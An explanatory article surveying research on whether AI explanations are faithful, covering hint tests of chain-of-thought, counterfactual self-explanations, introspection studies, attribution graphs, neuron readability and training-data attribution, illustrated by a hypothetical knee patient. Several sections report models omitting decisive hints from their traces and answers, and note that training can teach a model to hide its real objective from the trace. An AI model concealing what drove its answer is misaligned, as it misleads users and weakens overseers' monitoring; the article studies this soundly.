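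A trace is complete if it includes every critical cause of the answer, even if it leaves out some internal operations. If a page from a hospital's website led the chatbot to favour physiotherapy but the trace included only the patient's age, the trace would be incomplete.

Soundness means that the reasoning meets the proper standards, such as those of logic or law. Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason badly, but then contradict this by counting all four conditions as jointly necessary. The first position is easier to defend. If the chatbot recommended surgery because it had confused the meniscus with a ligament, a trace that showed the confusion would be unsound but very useful to the patient's doctor.

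Traces can fail these conditions without outside interference. A model may state that the long side of a triangle is 16, then add the correct value of 13 a few lines later without correcting the mistake. The answer is right, but a reader who followed the written steps would not reach it. Barez and colleagues suspect that the transformer's design causes such gaps, because many of its components process a question in parallel, while a trace can present only one line of reasoning.

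### The hint test

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they cannot simply compare the trace with the truth. The hint test gets round this by planting a cause. It has four steps:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model and record the answer. Suppose the question is how to treat a worn meniscus, and the model picks B, physiotherapy.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A".
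3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases mention the hint.

If 30 of 100 answers switch and the traces for 12 of those mention the professor, the rate is 12/30, or 40%. The other 70 traces don't count, because nothing shows that the hint affected them. The test works best when the program always picks the most likely token, because with random sampling some answers would switch even without the hint.

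Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023, using a subtler cue. They reordered the options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose B even when it was wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and according to Barez and colleagues, the explanations never mentioned the order. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two models trained to write long reasoning traces. In cases where the hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

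Those two figures became the standard evidence against traces, but later measurements vary much more. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on twelve open-weight models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and about 70% of those traces acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used was almost unrelated to its rate.

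DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its score in 2025. Young says the likely reasons are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The definition has a large effect even within the study, as Young showed by scoring the same traces in two ways. One method first searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. The other asked a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, whether each trace relied on the hint to reach its answer.

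| Kind of hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden tags contain this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

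Either a little over half or nearly all of the traces acknowledge the expert's opinion, depending on what counts as acknowledgement. A trace can name the professor but then argue from the facts, without ever presenting the professor's view as a reason. Whether to count that is a matter of judgement, so a single percentage for "faithfulness" means little unless the researchers also explain how they scored the traces. Self-explanations raise the same problem, since Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) found in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* that different measures of their faithfulness can disagree substantially.

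The patient can easily give the chatbot a hint without meaning to. If she mentions that her sister, a nurse, thinks she should have the operation, the chatbot may lean towards surgery but give only medical reasons for it. By the stricter count, reasoning traces left out an expert's influence nearly half the time.

The final answer reveals even less than the reasoning trace. Young searched the traces and the final answers separately for words connected with the hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this to mean that models suppress what they have recognised. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and models learn to omit their reasoning from them. Either way, someone who reads only the answer usually gets no sign of the hint.

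Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested commercial models as well, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in December 2025. The models mentioned a planted hint in 20.7% of trials. This number isn't comparable with Young's, because Mehta counted every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and had little reason to mention it. When Mehta then asked whether they had noticed any hints, the models said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that models see influential information and choose not to report it. But the question and its hint were still in the conversation, so a model could answer yes by processing that text again, whether or not the hint had affected its earlier answer.

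Mehta also tried to get models to disclose more of what influenced their answers. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100%, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. Their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points, and they followed the misleading hints more often. A patient who asks the chatbot to list everything that influenced its answer may therefore get a list that is partly made up.

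Training helps to explain why traces leave things out. For *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), researchers trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints, three quarters of which were correct, so a model could get about 75% of the problems right by copying the hints. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, taught the model to follow even the wrong hints, but its traces seldom mentioned them. With each of four modified training methods, the traces mentioned the hints substantially more often. These omissions are therefore not simply a fixed property of language models, though nobody has shown that the methods work for the less obvious influences on an ordinary conversation.

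Hint tests can also miss unfaithful traces, since they check for only one planted cause. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes earlier work in which models contradicted themselves without any hint. A model might answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with a plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments reaches a false conclusion, and the contradiction suggests that something other than the stated comparison determined both answers.

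### How much research depends on the trace

To find out how many researchers assume traces are faithful, Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chain of thought. They had GPT-4o rate each paper, from excerpts, on a five-level scale that runs from no claim about interpretability to a safety argument based on the trace. In 21.7% of the papers, a central method or safety claim would fail if the trace were unfaithful, and this share did not decline over the period. It was 40% among medical papers, though there were only 35.

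A language model did most of the sorting, so the overall percentage is an estimate. The researchers checked the medical, legal, financial and robotics papers more carefully. About a fifth of the papers draw conclusions that depend on an assumption the hint tests have made doubtful. Those conclusions may still be right, because some of the traces may be faithful.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete?

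In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replied to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues. They argue that the hint test confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. A trace compresses a vast parallel computation into a few sentences, so it has to leave things out. If it omits the professor but correctly reports other considerations that shaped the answer, it is incomplete, and calling it unfaithful is misleading.

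The researchers first reproduced the usual result. In three small models, at least 80% of the traces failed the hint test under every condition. They then ran other tests on the failed traces. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. If it did, the model was using the trace. More than 20% of the failed traces passed this test in many settings, and up to 60% did in one. In another test, they trained the model to forget a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the traces they could examine this way contained a step that affected the answer.

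Their own measure, faithful@k, gives the model several chances to mention the hint. The researchers generate many replies to the same question and keep the n replies that switch to the hinted answer. If c of those mention the hint, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen replies mentions it is

faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They average this over all the questions. Suppose ten replies switch and two of them mention the professor. With one reply, the chance of a mention is 20%. With four, it is 1 − 70/210, or 67%. If none of the ten mentions the professor, the chance is zero however many replies one draws.

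Zaman and Srivastava reason that more attempts should eventually produce a trace that includes the hint if it was omitted only for lack of space, but not if the model never reports that kind of influence. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the score of Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 rose to nearly 90% at sixteen attempts, while two other models' scores rose but stayed below 50%. The scores barely moved when the hint was a hidden tag or a pattern of black squares marking the answer. The researchers suspect that models treat a person's recommendation, but not formatting, as worth acknowledging. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, improved for all three hints, though less for the tags and squares.

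The high scores offer limited reassurance because they can occur even when most traces omit the professor. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, the chance of at least one mention in sixteen attempts would be 89%. But a patient receives only one reply, so 87 out of 100 patients would not read about the professor. The score also cannot fall as the number of attempts, k, grows, so a rise alone does not show that the traces that omitted the professor were merely abridged. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the measure cannot determine whether an individual trace was abridged. By their own reasoning, the flat scores for tags and squares point to real unfaithfulness.

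Their stronger evidence comes from causal mediation analysis, which splits the effect of the hint into two parts. Suppose a model gives "surgery" a probability of 10% when it sees no hint and has written an ordinary trace. The researchers add the professor's opinion but keep that old trace, and the probability rises to 30%. The hint's direct effect is 20 percentage points. Then they remove the opinion and insert the trace that the model wrote when it could see the hint, which never mentions a professor. If the probability is now 40%, the indirect effect, through the trace, is 30 points. (These figures are invented.)

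In the three small models, the indirect effect of the professor's opinion was reliably above zero on every task, even though the traces did not mention the professor. So the hint had changed the argument in the trace, which in turn had changed the answer. With hidden tags, which give the answer away, the direct effect was generally larger, as one would expect if the trace mostly rationalised a choice the model had already made.

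A patient who read such a trace would see real causes of the recommendation, but not what led the model to write them. The trace might list three good reasons for surgery that the model would never have written without her sister's opinion. She could confirm that each reason was true and still not realise that the model could have listed equally good reasons for physiotherapy.

In reply to this objection, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but say that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of faithfulness. Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to be complete, so they count one that omits a decisive cause as unfaithful. Their practical advice still holds, since Zaman and Srivastava also recommend checking traces by other means and do not claim that all traces are faithful. But the low rates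 in hint tests no longer support the broader claim that traces usually have nothing to do with the answer.

The evidence for the reply also has limits. Most of it comes from models with three to eight billion parameters. Zaman and Srivastava used a model to detect mentions of the hint, and only 36% of the traces it flagged actually mentioned it. But when they repeated two of their tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, they reached the same conclusions.

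The kind of task probably matters too. On a hard problem, a model may need to write out intermediate steps to get the answer, and then the trace is part of the computation. Barez and colleagues accept this, and also that an incomplete trace can help people monitor a model for misconduct. A question about a common knee complaint is easier, and the model could answer it without a trace, so the patient has less reason to assume that the model relied on the trace.

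Barez and colleagues answer the possible objection that this standard is unfair because people also rationalise their choices. They argue that in critical fields others can check a person's account against documents and licences, while people often use a model's reasoning trace without any such check. Training can also teach a model to keep its real objective out of the trace. Researchers may also inspect a model's internal activity in ways that would be unethical with a person.

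### Asking what would have changed the answer

A self-explanation is easier to check if it makes a prediction. The patient could ask the chatbot what would have led it to recommend surgery, rather than why it recommended physiotherapy. Suppose it replies, "If your knee locked, I would have suggested seeing a surgeon first." She can open a new chat, send her original message with "my knee locks" added, and see whether it suggests seeing a surgeon first.

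In a counterfactual self-explanation, a model shows what would have changed its answer by editing the input. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on film reviews. For example, a model might first classify a review that calls a film dull, predictable and unengaging as negative. It then edits the review as little as possible so that it would classify the new version as positive, perhaps by calling the film engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Finally, the model classifies the edited review without seeing the earlier steps. If the label flips, the researchers count the self-explanation as faithful. They repeated the test with pairs of sentences, where the model had to judge whether one followed from the other.

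| Model family | Parameters | Labels flipped, film reviews | Labels flipped, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 1 billion | 3% | 22% |
| Llama 3 | 3 billion | 44% | 21% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 80% | 65% |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 17% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 81% | 84% |
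| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 72 billion | 94% | 94% |

Across all settings, each doubling in model size was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points. Most of the gain came among the smaller models, and there was little left to gain between the two largest Qwen models. Larger models also tended to edit the words that human annotators had marked as important.

Kalyvas and colleagues then asked the models to list the decisive words before editing them. The edits became smaller and more like what a person would choose, which made the explanations more plausible. But the edits did not flip the label more reliably, and in many settings flipped it less often, so the explanations were not consistently more faithful.

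Flipping the label is a fairly easy test. The edited film review replaces all three criticisms, so it doesn't show whether changing "dull" alone would have been enough. The tasks also had only two labels, whereas the chatbot can respond to "my knee locks" by recommending surgery, an urgent scan or physiotherapy with a warning. The patient would need to send each version several times, because one changed reply could be chance. If the recommendation stays the same every time, she has good evidence, without needing any technical knowledge, that the chatbot's account of itself was wrong.

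### Training models to describe themselves

Models are often wrong about how they reach an answer. Even for a simple sum, a model may describe the method taught at school after partly using a different one. Training can make these explanations more accurate. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint, then removed the hint and recorded whether its answer changed, and to what. They then trained a copy of the model on these results to predict the effect of removing the hint.

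On new questions, the trained copy got the whole prediction right 83.4% of the time, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Llama-3.1-8B, a different model given the same training, got it right 58.1% of the time. Li and colleagues take the gap between the two trained models as evidence of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own workings that another model lacks. They found similar advantages when they trained models to describe internal patterns and to predict the effects of altering those patterns.

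Training a model to explain its behaviour can change that behaviour, so the training examples may go out of date and the model might learn to describe an earlier version of itself. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested this by training models on fixed explanations of the earlier version's behaviour while keeping the models' behaviour close to it. Where the old and new behaviour still differed, the models' explanations matched the new behaviour in 79% of cases for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals to answer. The effect disappeared when the researchers let the behaviour drift freely.

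These results are encouraging because the researchers checked every explanation against what the model did. But they cover narrow questions, such as whether one marked piece of the input changed the answer. Someone would have to identify the sister's opinion as a possible influence before a model trained this way could report on it. Li and colleagues also warn that in high-stakes cases people must always check such reports with more rigorous methods, and that better self-descriptions could lead users to trust a model too much.

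### Can a model observe its own workings?

Some researchers make the stronger claim that models can already notice their internal states without special training. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey tested this by adding the pattern of numbers that represents a concept, such as text in capitals, to a model's internal activity. Lindsey told the model that a "thought" might have been injected and asked whether it detected one. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 reported an injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They did so at the start of the reply, before they could have inferred the concept from their own words.

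Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for calling this introspection. First, the report must depend on internal states and not just on clues in the input, which is the privileged access that Li and colleagues looked for. Second, it must come from the model representing something about its own representations, which they call second-order computation. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passed a threshold would often be right, but it would not be observing itself in any interesting sense.

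Singh and colleagues found that one popular kind of experiment fails the first condition. In these experiments, researchers sort a model's internal states into groups and ask the model to predict the group for new sentences. They showed that a simple classifier could predict the group just as well from the words of the input alone. When they assigned labels unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the most common label.

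Concept injection meets the first condition by design, so Singh and colleagues added a control. In some trials they injected nothing but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Two open models that had seemed to detect injections often reported an injection in these trials too. The models still could not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart when they were given the option of saying that someone had manipulated the text. Their earlier success may have reflected a general sensitivity to anything unusual. The researchers couldn't run this control on the Claude models from the original experiment, and they conclude only that the evidence for introspection is insufficient.

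Other experiments support part of the original claim. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a path inside a model by which an injected concept suppresses the components that would otherwise produce the answer "no". The path is absent before post-training. These findings make a shallow bias towards saying yes a less likely explanation, although an internal anomaly detector could work the same way. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) separates detecting an injection from identifying the concept. It reports some evidence of introspection that survives its controls, but also results that depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

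A model's written answer may not match the signs of detection inside the model. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that open models show traces of an injection in the probabilities they compute, although the models answer by default that nothing happened. Giving the models a document about introspection made Qwen models more accurate but cut Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

Even if the original claim is correct, it would help the patient little. Detecting a foreign pattern one time in five, under the best laboratory settings, doesn't show that a model can report which of many ordinary influences led to a recommendation about her knee. She can also test the chatbot's explanation without knowing whether it can observe itself. To check an explanation that her sister's opinion made no difference, she can delete the sentence about her sister, ask again and see whether the recommendation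 changes.

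## Can an output be explained from inside the model or from its training data?

Deleting the sentence about her sister is the simplest kind of input attribution. Someone who can see the model's probabilities learns more from this test than the patient does. Suppose the reply has reached "For a tear like yours, first try". With the sister's opinion in the message, the model gives "surgery" a probability of 20%, and without it 5%. The sentence added 15 percentage points, although "physiotherapy" was the most likely word both times and the patient would probably have noticed nothing. (The figures about the patient in this section are invented.)

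### Deleting parts of the question

Deletion is harder to interpret when two parts of a message carry similar information. The patient's age suggests that her tear comes from wear, and so does pain that has lasted for months. Suppose the model gives "physiotherapy" these probabilities:

| What the message mentions | Probability of "physiotherapy" |
|---|---|
| Age and duration of pain | 60% |
| Age only | 55% |
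| Duration only | 35% |
| Neither | 20% |

Deleting the duration loses 5 points, deleting the age loses 25, and deleting both loses 40, which is 10 more than the sum of the separate losses. The duration looks almost irrelevant when only it is deleted because the remaining age makes up for it.

A widely used method called SHAP deals with this by adding the parts in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. If the age comes first, it adds 35 points and the duration then adds 5. If the duration comes first, it adds 15 points and the age then adds 25. On average, the age adds 30 points and the duration adds 10, for a total of 40.

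So the duration is worth 5 points by one method and 10 by the other, and both figures are correct. Deletion shows what would happen if the patient left the duration out, while SHAP divides the credit between the two facts. SHAP requires four versions of the message when there are two parts, but it would require more than a million for twenty parts, so in practice programs test only a sample.

Other methods calculate how sensitive the probability is to a tiny change in the numbers that represent each word, without deleting any words. Barez and colleagues report that some attribution methods are insensitive to the model's parameters, and that others react to changes in the input that make no difference to the model. A method that highlights much the same words whatever the parameters are cannot be describing what this particular model did.

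Input attribution and several methods for looking inside models can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are random numbers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold a thousand tests on pure noise produce about fifty false findings. The paper proposes treating every explanation of a model as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and a test against rival explanations. A researcher who has highlighted "52" and "torn" in the patient's question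 could start by running the same program on an untrained network. If the highlights look just as sensible there, they reveal little about the trained network.

### Tracing the steps inside

Even reliable highlighting would not show whether the model treated the patient's age as a sign of wear or as a reason to avoid an operation. To find out, researchers have to follow the computation between the question and the answer. An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps that led a model to one token.

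The obvious parts to put in such a diagram are neurons, the small units in a network that each produce a single number. But many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous one, in an image model, responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, therefore replace the neurons with something easier to read:

1. They train a second network to reproduce what the model's neurons pass on, using a much larger set of units called features. A penalty keeps all but a hundred or so switched off at each token, and many of the features turn out to match recognisable concepts.
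2. They run the prompt with the features in place of the neurons. Wherever the copy departs from the original they add a correction, so that the output matches exactly.
3. They draw an arrow from each active feature to every later one it affects. The strength of an arrow is the feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the connection. If a feature for "torn" has an activity of 2 and a connection of 0.4 to a feature for wear and tear, it contributes 0.8.
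4. They remove the parts that contribute little. This typically cuts the number of features in the graph to a tenth, while the behaviour it explains falls by only 20%.
5. They return to the original model, suppress a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes the copy, which may work differently from the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also showed a direct path from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the model's answer to "Sacramento",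 which confirmed that the model used the intermediate step.

The same researchers asked the model for 36 + 59. It found the answer by two routes at once. One route estimated the sum by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gave a total near 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

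When the researchers asked the model how it got this answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two routes. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to do arithmetic through a separate process that adjusts its weights.

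A medical example comes closer to the knee patient's case. The researchers described to the model a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe abdominal pain, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, and asked which one other symptom a doctor should ask about. The model answered "visual disturbances". According to the graph, the pregnancy and, less strongly, the blood pressure activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt never named. Those features then activated others for its remaining symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of the bile-duct and gallbladder disorders that the graph showed as the rival diagnosis.

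A doctor could use that explanation because it shows which diagnosis led to the answer. But that was a textbook case. In a different case, a 45-year-old man had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain. Features for heart failure and for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart, both pushed the model towards "chest pain". The heart failure features received input from the swollen ankles, as they should, but the acute coronary syndrome features received only weak input from any of the listed symptoms. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was weighing one diagnosis against the other.

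The researchers estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Even these examples capture only a small fraction of what the model computed. The graphs also take as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step, and do not explain why it draws on them. This is a serious gap for someone who wants to know whether the chatbot favoured physiotherapy because the patient named it last, since word order could well affect which words the model draws on.

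Tracing also takes human labour, which *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) puts at a few hours even for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours a token, the 300-token reply to the patient would take 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. Nobody would trace every "the" and "your", but someone would have to decide which tokens conveyed the recommendation.

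### Are single neurons readable after all?

Much of the work of building an attribution graph goes into replacing the neurons. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from October 2026, suggests that this may be less necessary than researchers thought. It estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand 2 to 4%. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, by its most generous measure.

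Better tools and newer models account for some of that difference, but a good deal depends on what counts as one job for a neuron. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", where those letters are no longer next to each other. These triggers might seem unrelated to someone who had not watched the neuron develop. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and warns against taking the percentage too precisely.

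Two later studies provide firmer tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write short descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is a fairly easy test, because a passage about Colorado, for example, is easy to tell from one about soup. In a harder test, they used the descriptions to simulate the neurons' strong activity token by token, and the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron. They also say that some neurons mix unrelated roles.

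*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper. These triggers look unrelated, but the neuron's effect is to raise the probability of "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. The researchers usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

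Readable neurons would make attribution graphs easier to build, since Ameisen and colleagues note that their method also works with neurons in place of the trained features, but the explanations might still be long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measures how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rises about twentyfold. A researcher might be able to read every neuron that contributed to "physiotherapy" and still have far too many to describe to a patient.

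### Putting internal states into words

Another approach is to have a language model write the description. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start from a model's internal state, the list of numbers it holds at one position in the text, partway through its layers. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, describes this state in a few short paragraphs. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the squared difference between the original and rebuilt numbers.

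Suppose a state had only two numbers, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reconstructor produced 0.4 and 0.6. The squared difference would be 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. A program that ignored the description and always guessed the average state, say 0.2 and 0.4, would have a squared difference of 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. Using the description removes three quarters of that error, so the score is 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75, where 1 is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached scores of 0.6 to 0.8 with real models, averaged over many states.

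This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers checked for one by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The score dropped only slightly, so the descriptions seem to convey information mostly through the ordinary meaning of their words. The verbaliser's initial training is more worrying. It wrote nonsense without any, so the researchers first trained it on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would attend to in a text. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. Some of what appears to describe the model's state may therefore reflect Claude's guesses about what such a description should contain.

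There is evidence that the descriptions pick up real causes. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. The reconstructor turned both versions into numbers, and the researchers added the difference to the model's state. When the added change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

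The method also helped to explain a stranger output. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, Russian came up in the descriptions well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" did not stop the model from answering in Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply had been left in the original language. The explanation from inside the model had led to an explanation in the training data, which people could check directly.

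The main failure is that the descriptions can contain invented details. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the description of the rhyme quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims at a substantial rate, and further training did not reduce that rate. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens.

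Those checks cover only claims about the text. Suppose a description of the patient's case mentioned a sister who is a surgeon and a tear caused by wear. Anyone who read the patient's message could see that her sister is a nurse. But the cause of the tear isn't in the message, so the model might have inferred it, or the verbaliser might have made it up. The verbaliser is also a language model, and it can draw conclusions that were never in the state it is describing.

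It is also expensive. For Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the main stage of training took a day and a half on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71. That is 576 chip-hours, or about $1,700 at an assumed rent of three dollars per chip-hour, which a university department could afford. Larger models cost much more. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing the state at every token of a 300-token reply would produce 150,000 tokens for a person or another model to read.

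### Looking for the source in the training data

The Russian replies show why people may prefer an explanation that traces a reply to a document. OLMoTrace searches the training text for the wording of a reply and keeps the longest matches, which are those that adding a word at either end would break. If the reply says "exercise is the recommended first treatment for a degenerative tear", the tool might find "recommended first treatment for a degenerative tear" in a hospital leaflet.

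The match proves that the phrase was in the training text, but not that the model produced it because of that leaflet. The model may have learned the same advice from hundreds of other documents that worded it differently. A model can also repeat an idea without repeating any phrase long enough to match.

Influence estimates try to measure the effect itself. They rely on the loss, a number that is higher the less probable the model makes a given text. For each weight in the model, the gradient shows how much the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. When the model trains on a document, each weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on that document. The effect of that step on the loss for some later answer is approximately

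change in loss on the answer ≈ −η × (g_answer · g_document),

where η is the size of the step, each g is a list of gradients, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results.

In a model with two weights and a step size of 0.1, if the gradients for a leaflet are 2 and −1, training on it changes the weights by −0.2 and +0.1. The change in an answer's loss is the sum of each weight change multiplied by the answer's gradient for that weight. If the gradients for the answer "physiotherapy" are 1 and 1, its loss changes by −0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. This multiplies the answer's probability by about 1.1, which would raise it from 54% to 60%. One real document among billions has a far smaller effect. A method called TracIn calculates such sums at several checkpoints saved during training and adds them up.

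Influence functions instead start from the finished model and estimate the effect of giving the document slightly more weight. A version that Barez and colleagues derive is

influence = −g_answerᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ g_document.

The matrix G measures how strongly the model's predictions across the training set react to changes in its weights. Inverting it scales down changes that would disturb many other predictions, and the small constant λ ensures the inversion is possible. A negative result means giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more probable.

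This correction can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that in the example above the matrix assigns 4 to the first weight and 1 to the second, with no interaction between them. The influence is then −(2/4 − 1/1) = +0.5, so giving the leaflet more weight in training would make "physiotherapy" less probable, even though the training step on it made the word more probable. Both calculations are correct, but a patient told only that the leaflet "influenced" her answer would not know which calculation this referred to.

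The matrix is also too large to compute in full. For a model with eight billion weights it would have 64 quintillion entries, so researchers approximate it. A single layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs would need 256 trillion entries. A common shortcut replaces them with two smaller tables with 32 million entries in total, which makes the result less accurate. Barez and colleagues warn that approximation errors build up over training and that the results vary with chance factors such as the order of the data. Researchers could check an estimate by retraining the model without the document, but for a large model that is far too expensive to do routinely.

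Influential training documents can also seem unrelated to the output. Barez and colleagues describe a model that had to translate a short English text about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. One of the most influential training samples was an English account of a singer's career, with clumsy Chinese translations between the lines. It had nothing to do with dogs, but it presumably helped teach the model how to handle English followed by Chinese. For the same reason, the document that most influenced the patient's answer might be a page about shoulders that recommends exercise before surgery.

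### Who can use these methods?

| Method | Access it requires | Money and expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting parts of the input | A chat window, or the model's probabilities for precise results | Cheap, but the user has to allow for chance |
| Attribution graphs | The weights and internal activity | Costly training of the replacement features, then hours of a specialist's time for each short prompt |
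| Natural language autoencoders | The weights and internal activity | Training two copies of the model, and someone able to spot inventions |
| Matching training text | The complete training text | A large searchable index, which a layperson can then use |
| Influence estimates | The weights and the training text | Heavy computation and specialist knowledge |

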